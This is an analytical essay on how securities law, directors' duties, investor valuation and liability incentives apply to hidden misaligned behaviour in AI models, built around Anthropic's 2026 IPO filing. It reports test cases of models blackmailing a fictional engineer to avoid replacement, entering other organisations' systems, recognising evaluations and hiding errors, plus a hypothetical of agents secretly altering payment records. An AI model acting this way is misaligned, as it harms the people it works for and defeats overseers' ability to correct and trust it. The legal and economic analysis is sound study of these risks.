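Section 11 covers hidden behaviour less fully than the phrase "virtually absolute" suggests. A filing that says a company's agents have never deleted records without permission is untrue if one of them has, even if nobody at the company knew. The rule is different when a filing leaves out a risk. In *Silverstrand Investments v. AMAG Pharmaceuticals* (2013), buyers sued because a drug company had sold shares without mentioning 23 reports of serious reactions to its main product. A federal appeals court revived part of the case, but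 it required buyers suing over an undisclosed risk to allege that the company had known about it.

Statements of opinion also get some protection. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere statement such as "we believe this model is safe to release" is not untrue just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that view. For example, a reasonable investor would probably want to know if a developer based its opinion on tests that it knew the model had recognised as tests.

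The time limit on section 11 claims also favours the company. Buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue, so if a fault in Claude stayed hidden until 2030, nobody could bring such a claim over the 2026 filing.

### Fraud, and whose knowledge counts

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, applies to more than the registration statement. A system card, a blog post or an interview can lead to a claim if it misleads people who buy or sell the company's securities. The investor must prove scienter, meaning that the defendant intended to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless about misleading them. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts alleged in the complaint must make scienter at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The investor must also show that the deception caused the loss.

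The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a company can violate this rule by telling a half-truth but not by a pure omission. A developer that publishes no test results is therefore safer from a fraud claim than one that publishes only the good ones.

Courts usually look for scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness, in the executives who made or approved a statement. Investors would struggle to prove fraud if a researcher saw a transcript of an agent hiding its errors but nobody told the executives, and they would have no case if the agent hid its errors from everybody.

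### Warning of something that has already happened

Risk factors usually say that an event "may" or "could" happen, which can mislead investors if it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network had exposed users' private data, and its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a fraud claim over those reports to proceed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

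The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The court held that the warning could mislead even if the misuse had not yet harmed Facebook's business. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the case. The Sixth Circuit was more lenient in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), reasoning that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future and learn little from them about the present. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so it would probably face the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule.

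The SEC can also act on its own. In October 2024, Unisys, an information technology company, agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that the company had described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical even though it knew of two intrusions.

### What directors have to monitor

Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, makes these suits hard to win. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, shareholders must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems or consciously ignored problems reported through it. Any damages go to the company.

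*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that killed three people. The court let the claim proceed because the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though the company made little but ice cream. In 2021 the same court system allowed a claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 Max crashes. That claim settled for $237.5 million.

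Model safety is about as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that never asked for reports on misaligned behaviour would risk liability, particularly after the summer of 2026. Directors aren't liable merely for failing to catch that behaviour. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to attack its customers, because the shareholders had shown neither bad faith nor a violation of law. Anthropic's directors could point to the company's search of its own test records and its pause in riskier training.

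Public shareholders have few other ways to challenge that board. As thezvi explains, the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, and a trust elects most of the directors.

### What Anthropic's filing warns of

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running. Models could also gain access to other parties' systems against a user's intentions, and misaligned behaviour could have more severe consequences as models gain autonomy. If Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, the current models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

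The passages that come closest to describing hidden behaviour by AI models are in a September draft of Anthropic's IPO filing, which Reuters reviewed. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the company's warning that models could "conceal or manipulate information". Anthropic also wrote that models' potential awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that unexpected capabilities might not be discovered until after release, when they had already caused significant safety incidents.

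Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that customers could sue it over an agent's actions even if they configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* lists bodily injury, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances among the possible harms. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic may not be able to buy insurance for some of these harms on commercially reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

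Another developer's accident could hurt Anthropic too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes a warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* points out that the company's prospectus lists several things as possibilities even though they had already been reported.

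| Warning | Already on record |
|---|---|
| Models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail" | Claude Opus 4 did so in a test in May 2025 |
| Models could gain access to other parties' systems | Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests |
| Models may be aware of evaluations | Anthropic had reported such awareness in Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic may fail to notice faster development in time | The filing itself says that this has happened |

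The blackmail warning is, in theory, the easiest to challenge. IBTimes UK reports that the filing presents such behaviour as a concern about advanced future systems, without claiming that Claude behaves this way now. But Claude Opus 4 threatened to leak an engineer's private information to avoid being replaced in 84% of runs of one test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Anthropic can reasonably reply that the engineer was fictional, so no real person suffered the harm the filing warns of, and that it had published the result itself more than a year before the sale.

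The warning about outside systems is more open to challenge, because those intrusions had actually happened. However, Anthropic disclosed them well before the sale, and a fraud claim generally fails if the market already knew the truth. Courts are less settled on how far public information outside the filing can cure a misleading statement under section 11. A developer that had kept its intrusions private would face a much greater risk of such a claim.

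### Candid about the dangers, vague about the odds

Several commentators find the length of Anthropic's risk warnings remarkable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors, or 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic.

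The length of a company's risk disclosures is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mills's figures include 50,400 words from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers that nobody expects to pose alignment risks. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its shorter list doesn't show that it said too little about xAI's models.

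OpenAI has not published a prospectus to compare, though *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that it may go public early next year. Companies can begin the process of going public confidentially, but AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that they must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors.

thezvi thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". On this reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as prosaic, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% only weeks earlier. "Could pose" is a mild way to describe odds like that, though Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, which the company had no duty to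 adopt.

Extinction is the risk least relevant to shareholder lawsuits, because no shareholders would survive to sue. Investors have more use for information about ordinary failures: how often agents exceed their permissions, how much the company spends on preventing this, and how much an incident costs. The September draft included no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in one week in July.

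Even so, some of the admissions are unusually frank. By telling investors that its models may recognise safety tests, Anthropic also gives customers, insurers and regulators a reason not to rely too heavily on its test results, which are its main evidence of safety. Overall, Anthropic seems candid about the kinds of failure that could happen but says much less about how likely they are, perhaps partly because it doesn't know.

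Candid disclosures also give other plaintiffs evidence. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cite executives' past warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. An injured customer suing for negligence could use the prospectus's warning about evaluations in the same way, to help prove that the harm was foreseeable.

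### METR's findings as evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report whose topics included how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded in a November review that the report had understated the speedup. Such a finding is attractive to a shareholder's lawyer because it comes from an outside body with access to the company's data.

METR also published a separate 11-week investigation on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

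METR's investigation would be most useful for proving what Anthropic knew. METR used Anthropic's own scores for unreleased models and interviewed its researchers, so Anthropic could hardly say it lacked the information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

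A lawsuit based on the August report would still face serious obstacles:

- The August report was not the registration statement, so section 11 would apply only if the S-1 repeated the error.
- METR's investigation was public 13 days before the share sale. IPO buyers would struggle to show that the August report had deceived them, whereas somebody who bought Anthropic's securities privately in September would have a better argument.
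- Some of METR's evidence did not exist in August. It drew on three recent internal models, and the last of them finished training in September or October.
- Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. McCandlish said that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Federal law normally prevents shareholders from demanding such documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

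Shareholders would also have to show that the understatement cost them money, but investors may regard faster research as good news. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. A buyer who learned that AI was speeding up research sooner than expected might well have paid more for the shares. The claim would be stronger if the acceleration had led to an accident or a regulator's order that investors would have expected had the report been accurate.

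The amended S-1 raises a closer dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either observed or expected acceleration can meet. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the evidence differently and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had apparently been crossed already. A court would probably treat Anthropic's sentence as an opinion. Under *Omnicare*, investors would need to identify facts that the company had left out, and the most useful ones may be among the redactions.

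Earlier drafts of the filing could provide further evidence. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes an initial filing on 1 June and five amendments, all confidential, and compares the first draft with the public version to infer what the SEC had questioned. A shareholder could use the same method to see when each warning first appeared. If Anthropic had weakened a warning between drafts without new evidence to justify the change, a plaintiff would ask why.

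### If the behaviour appears after the sale

Suppose several banks discover in March 2027 that Claude agents have been quietly altering payment records since the previous autumn, and Anthropic's shares fall by a third. Whether shareholders can recover their losses depends mainly on what people at Anthropic knew on 18 November, when its registration statement took effect.

| What people knew on 18 November | Company, section 11 | Directors and underwriters, section 11 | Fraud, Rule 10b-5 |
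|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew, and no available test would have shown it | Only if the filing stated something untrue | Probably not liable | No |
| Nobody knew, but a reasonable investigation would have shown it | Only if the filing stated something untrue | Probably liable for any untrue statement | Only if ignoring the risk was reckless |
| Researchers knew, but executives did not | Probably liable | Depends on how well they investigated | Uncertain |
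| Executives knew, and the filing said only that it "could" happen | Probably liable | Probably liable if they knew or failed to investigate | Probably liable |

The first two rows cover most hidden behaviour, and they favour the company. Anthropic's warning that models may recognise evaluations also helps the company, because a buyer who had read it could hardly claim that they took clean test results as proof of safety. But a general warning does not excuse a false statement about the present. If the filing had said that Anthropic monitored every agent's actions when it monitored only some of them, the company could be liable even though nobody had foreseen the altered records.

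The third row is the hardest to apply because a large developer runs so many tests that somebody may have seen a version of almost any behaviour. One of Anthropic's intrusions went unrecognised in the company's records for months. An unread transcript probably doesn't count as knowledge, but a researcher's message describing the problem to a manager could well count. Shareholders would therefore look for internal messages before test logs.

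No public report describes a shareholder suit against a frontier AI laboratory over its statements about misaligned behaviour. The nearest cases concern products that allegedly fell short of what companies had promised. In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued over new AI features for Siri, alleging that the company had announced them without a working prototype. According to Grogan-Fenn's *AI Angst* (2025), they claimed that Apple had no reasonable basis to believe it could deliver the features in time. Two months later, after Tesla's robotaxis braked abruptly and drove in the wrong lane during a public test, a shareholder sued the company, alleging that it had overstated its self-driving technology. Asianet Newsable's *‘Scum Of The Earth’* reports that the suit covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and June 2025.

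Both suits compare a confident public statement with what the company allegedly knew. A suit over the altered payment records would do the same, and Anthropic's later statements might be easier to attack than its prospectus. Once the first bank had reported the problem, the company could not safely keep telling investors only that its agents "could" take unauthorised actions. Alphabet was sued over that kind of quarterly report, filed after its engineers had found the bug but before the public knew about it.

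## How investors price the risk

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its models could misbehave but did not say how likely this was, so the buyers had to estimate the cost themselves. Nobody appears to have shown how much this risk lowers the price of an AI developer's shares, but a simple valuation can at least show which consequences would matter most.

### Four ways to lose value

Misaligned behaviour can reduce a company's value through four channels:

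- Direct losses, such as damages, clean-up and legal fees.
- Lost or delayed sales, when customers leave or put off using agents.
- A higher cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors demand for financing the company.
- Restrictions on the whole industry, which can follow an accident at any developer.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gives a similar list in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. He describes rogue models as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems.

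Consider an invented developer that produces no spare cash for nine years. In the tenth year it has sales of $700 billion and keeps 20% of them, or $140 billion, as cash. That cash flow then grows by 4% a year forever. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the company is worth

$140 billion ÷ (10% − 4%) ÷ 1.10⁹ = $990 billion

The first division gives the value of all the cash as of year nine, and the second converts it into today's money.

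| Channel | Assumed shock | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses | One uninsured bill of $20 billion, paid now | $20 billion (2%) |
| Delayed sales | All the cash arrives a year late | $90 billion (9%) |
| Higher cost of capital | Investors require 10.5% instead of 10% | $113 billion (11%) |
| Industry restrictions | The company keeps 17% of sales instead of 20% | $148 billion (15%) |

The $20 billion direct loss does the least damage because it happens once, while the other shocks affect every later year. It is still far more than any developer is known to have paid over misaligned behaviour.

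The ranking depends on the size of each shock. The figure for restrictions is based on a valuation by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who valued Anthropic at $1.475 trillion in October. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he thought the company's mix of products could earn an operating margin of 32.5%. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that he cut this by about 15%, to 27.5%, to allow for "regulatory drag". That allowance covers all regulation, so misaligned behaviour would explain only part of it.

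Adding half a percentage point to the cost of capital for this risk alone is probably too much. Damodaran's rate for Anthropic, 9.74%, is only 0.58 points above the median for American companies, and that gap has to cover every way Anthropic is riskier. In standard finance theory, an accident that hurts one company lowers its expected profits but shouldn't raise its cost of capital much, because investors can spread their money across many companies. They can't as easily avoid a backlash that hits all AI developers and their suppliers together. Industry-wide restrictions therefore look like the most important channel, since they can reduce profits and also raise the return investors demand.

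Damodaran also assumed a 10% chance that Anthropic fails and loses half its value, which lowers his estimate by about 5%. If fear of a serious accident doubled that chance, the estimate would fall by roughly another $78 billion. His best case was $4.04 trillion and his worst was minus $373 billion, although limited liability means that shares can't be worth less than zero. Even a 10% discount for misaligned behaviour would be hard to detect in a range that wide.

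Aswath Damodaran later cut his valuation of Anthropic by roughly $100 billion because of higher computing costs and greater regulatory drag, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The article doesn't give separate figures for the two.

### Measuring a market reaction

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They use earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and then calculate

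abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

for each day around the news. The sum over a few days is the cumulative abnormal return. Suppose a share normally moves by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. If the market falls 2% on the day of an incident, the predicted return is −2.4%, so an actual fall of 5% gives an abnormal return of −2.6%.

Share prices also move for reasons nobody can identify. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day, its three-day sum has a standard deviation of about 5.2%. A single incident must then move the price by more than 10% to be clearly distinguishable from chance. For the company in the example, a 10% move is about $100 billion, five times the direct loss in the table. Averaging 25 similar incidents would lower the threshold to about 2%, but listed developers have not disclosed nearly that many intrusions.

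The best-known market reaction to an AI failure came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement. This was an ordinary error rather than an alignment failure. Microsoft had also presented its own AI search engine the day before, so some of the fall may have reflected fear of competition.

No published study seems to have measured how share prices respond to misaligned behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) assembles much of the necessary data. It compares 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in half of the matched cases. The study leaves the link to fines, lawsuits and share returns to later research, so it is not yet known whether the undisclosed incidents cost investors anything.

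Other event studies concern advances in AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares tend to rise and fall with AI stocks to companies whose shares do not. In the five days after a major model release by one of five leading developers, the more exposed group outperformed the other by 1.7%. Adjusting for other common influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9% and weakened the statistical support for it.

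*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of working with few events. It tracks 31 companies from one day before to one day after news about AI agents in early 2026. The clearest pattern came in late February, when trading in the older service companies that agents might replace rose to about twice its normal level. But trading also doubled at the control companies, so something other than the threat to older services probably contributed.

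### Anthropic's price from July to November

An event study of the summer's intrusions would have very little useful share-price data. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until 19 November. Meta is listed, but it earns most of its revenue from advertising, which one intrusion during a test would hardly affect.

The share prices of the developers' partners are also an imprecise measure of how investors price alignment risk. Suppose a technology company worth $3 trillion owns $100 billion of Anthropic. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, the partner would lose $10 billion, or 0.3% of its own value, which is well within a normal day's movement. The partner may also sell chips or computing to Anthropic's rivals, and gain if customers switch to them.

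Private valuations roughly indicate what investors think of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its May funding round. In mid-August, after the intrusions had become public, several of its backers expected an IPO valuation of $2 trillion or more (Gerut, 2026). On 6 September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the company about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to AllMind.

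Later that month Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports how prospective buyers valued the company afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Buyers' estimate | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
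| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | Coxon's resignation |
| Late October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | Anthropic's briefing on its finances |
| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | A 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 share index |

The large reductions therefore followed financial news and a market rout. The safety news may still have had an effect, since buyers might otherwise have expected even more than $2 trillion. But an effect close to the $500 billion or more that buyers took off after the financial briefing would probably have been noticed.

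Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, but growth had slowed. thezvi estimates from prediction markets that this ordinary revenue news lowered the company's value by only about 4%, because traders already knew that it had been through a difficult period.

The rout of 5 November is better evidence of how investors price the risk of restrictions on the industry. After large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, investors feared closer scrutiny of AI and delays in building data centres. Nvidia fell 9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion of value in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Buyers' estimates for Anthropic fell by about 14%, close to the 15% in the table of channels. But voters' complaints about data centres had much to do with electricity bills and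 water, so misaligned behaviour can explain only some of this fall, and possibly very little.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners, as well as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

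Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 the next day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering price is a poor measure of how investors reacted to the statement, since they place most of their orders before the day the price is set. The 17% rise on the first day of trading is not much better. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy shares whatever they think of a company's safety, would take up to 30% of the offering by the end of the year. Some other buyers may have feared missing out. It would be just as hard to attribute the fall of nearly 9% on 20 November to the statement.

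Bonds should in principle measure the risk more cleanly than shares, because lenders share in a company's failure but not in its success beyond repayment. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt, which ranks behind other loans, yields about 8.5%. But Anthropic's computing commitments give lenders enough reason to worry, even without alignment risk. Bond prices are also of little use for measuring the risk of extinction because, as thezvi points out, shares and bonds would perform identically if it happened.

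Even a long record of daily share prices would not show how investors price alignment risk, because safety news is often also news about capability. An agent that breaks into a well-defended company is dangerous, but customers will pay for the same skill to find flaws in their own systems. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is similarly ambiguous. A change in share price reflects only the net effect of the news, and only the part investors had not expected.

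### What customers did

Customers' behaviour is easier to connect to fear of failure. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their adoption of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions, and another in which more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. Respondents who want insurance may not buy it. Neither survey isolates misaligned behaviour, and "errors and malfunctions" mostly describes unreliability.

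The survey figure implies a modest loss for the hypothetical developer. If 60% of its customers delayed their purchases by six months and the rest bought on time, its value would fall by about 3%, or $28 billion. The loss would be larger if the delaying customers bought from a competitor instead.

Spending data show little sign that customers are pulling back. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million each with Anthropic in the year to 30 September, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Most of that year came before the intrusions became public, so the third quarter, which began in July, is more informative. Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slower growth in that quarter to a shortage of computing capacity, cheaper open-source models and competition from OpenAI, which gained market share.

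OpenAI won business even though its agents had carried out the worst of the attacks, which counts against the expectation that customers will punish unsafe developers. Customers may have reasoned that a failure during a hacking test was little guide to how an office assistant would behave, or they may just have preferred OpenAI's new models.

### Whether safety work earns a return

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety helps sales. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* adds that Anthropic's support for regulation helps it recruit and keep the best researchers.

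Safety work can also cost a developer money by delaying its products. Amodei told CNBC on the first day of trading that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely. For the invented developer, a reputation for safety that permanently added 5% to sales would be worth about $50 billion. If earning that reputation delayed all the developer's cash flows by six months, the delay would cost about $46 billion, cancelling most of the gain. The return is much better if the work also prevents an accident that would lead to restrictions on the industry, but competitors would share that benefit without paying for it.

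Anthropic's growth is consistent with Amodei's argument but doesn't prove it, because its models were also among the best available. The recruiting advantage may be weakening. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes the company as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

### Extinction risk and interest rates

Share prices are especially bad at measuring the risk of human extinction, so some economists have looked at interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be much richer also save less, because they will have less need for the money. In both cases people lend less, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise.

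A standard formula expresses this:

r = ρ + δ + γg

In the formula r = ρ + δ + γg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 2, growth at 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 4%. Adding a 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 7%, but so does raising expected growth to 3% instead. A high rate would therefore suggest that investors expected AI to change the world, but not whether they expected it to go well.

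In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, which the simple theory did not predict. The falls exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

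In the simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because γ is set at 2. An extreme outcome could be either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs savings, so a lower chance of one doesn't establish that investors felt safer.

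Economists have proposed several other explanations. Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households and produces a safe interest rate near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, everyone else may want to save more. Howard Kung and James Paron, whose work is discussed in thetwocents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer and lowers their yields.

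A more basic doubt is whether people would stop saving if they feared extinction. Savings are useful only if people survive, and someone who thinks the odds are bad may still prefer to prepare for survival. The formula accounts for the lower chance of using the money, but it assumes that investors act on that chance. Few households are likely to have changed their pensions because of that risk.

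## Whether liability encourages companies to look for hidden behaviour

Courts, insurers and investors can respond to hidden behaviour only after somebody finds it, and the developer is usually in the best position to look. Liability gives the developer a reason to look, because a fault it finds and fixes can't lead to further claims. But Ramakrishnan argues that liability also discourages looking, because a company that investigates its product creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew of the risk. If it knew and did nothing, a jury may add punitive damages.

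Makers of toxic chemicals have the same problem, but regulators can require them to test their products and disclose the dangers. AI developers have far fewer such duties. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because the companies that build frontier models hold most of the expertise and data on them.

### When a search pays

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search for a serious hidden fault in an agent that it will keep selling either way. The search pays if

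q × f × D > C + q × (1 − f) × K

Here q is the chance that the search finds a fault, and f is the chance that the developer can then fix it. D is the damages the developer expects to pay if the fault stays in the product, K is the extra damages it expects to pay if it knew about the fault, and C is the cost of the search.

Suppose a search for hidden behaviour costs $3 million and has a 40% chance of finding a fault. The developer expects to pay $50 million for an unfixed fault, plus another $100 million if it knew about the fault.

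| Chance of fixing the fault | Expected damages avoided | Search cost plus expected extra damages | Does the search pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $18 million | $7 million | Yes |
| 30% | $6 million | $31 million | No |

With these figures, the search is worthwhile only if the chance of a fix is above about 72%. That threshold is hard to meet for misaligned behaviour. In a later assessment of its models' intrusions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its targets were real. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models still did so in roughly 30%.

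Victims often don't notice the harm from hidden behaviour, which further weakens a developer's incentive to look for it by lowering D, the damages the developer expects if it stays ignorant. K also includes more than punitive damages, because the developer's knowledge can help a customer get past the liability cap in its contract, help shareholders prove fraud, and give an insurer grounds to cancel a policy.

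The formula leaves out the fact that a record of careful testing helps a developer defend itself against a negligence claim. This benefit of searching is largest where a jury would consider it careless not to search, as it might for sandbox escapes after July 2026, and much smaller for a kind of behaviour that nobody has yet thought to look for.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages. Strict liability could also make developers more reluctant to keep evidence of what their models did. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have logs showing that the model took part in a cyberattack, but if anyone can download the model, victims will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury might find the riskier form of release careless,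 but strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so it lacks this check. Legislatures could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would weaken deterrence too much.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more favourable to liability without fault and argues that it generally makes insurers better at reducing risk. One plausible reason is that a company has less to gain from hiding its carelessness if it must pay whether or not it was careless. This reasoning applies to ordinary compensation, but not to the punitive damages in K.

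Publishing the results is even harder to justify financially. A developer can fix a fault quietly and keep most of the benefit, whereas publication mainly helps its competitors, their customers and people with claims against the developer. Weil is otherwise optimistic about liability, but says in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone can't solve this public-good problem in safety research.

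### Breach reports and anaesthetists' claims

Companies that suffer cyberattacks already behave much as Ramakrishnan fears. Their insurers often send a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who hires the technical investigators. One reason for putting a lawyer in charge is legal privilege, which lets a company withhold from its opponents some communications with its lawyers and some material prepared for a lawsuit.

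Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, argue that the secrecy created by legal privilege makes companies less secure. They interviewed lawyers and security, risk and insurance professionals. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* summarises their finding that lawyers try to avoid a paper trail both in risk assessments before an attack and in reports after it. Engineers may then lack a written account of what went wrong.

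Courts often reject these claims of privilege, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. This may make the problem worse, since a lawyer who expects the claim to fail has more reason to keep the findings out of writing. The interviews are good evidence of how lawyers behave, but not of how many later attacks a fuller report would have prevented.

Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by pooling confidential claims files and using them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage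 fell from 56% to 32%.

Better drugs and equipment presumably contributed, so the project doesn't account for the whole improvement. But it avoided the disincentive in the formula by using closed claims, meaning cases that the parties had already resolved, so a doctor's file could no longer increase the damages in that case. AI developers would find this hard to copy because a lawsuit can take years, and by then the model may be obsolete.

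### Whether insurers make companies safer

Insurers can encourage companies to search for hidden behaviour by charging lower premiums to those that do. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

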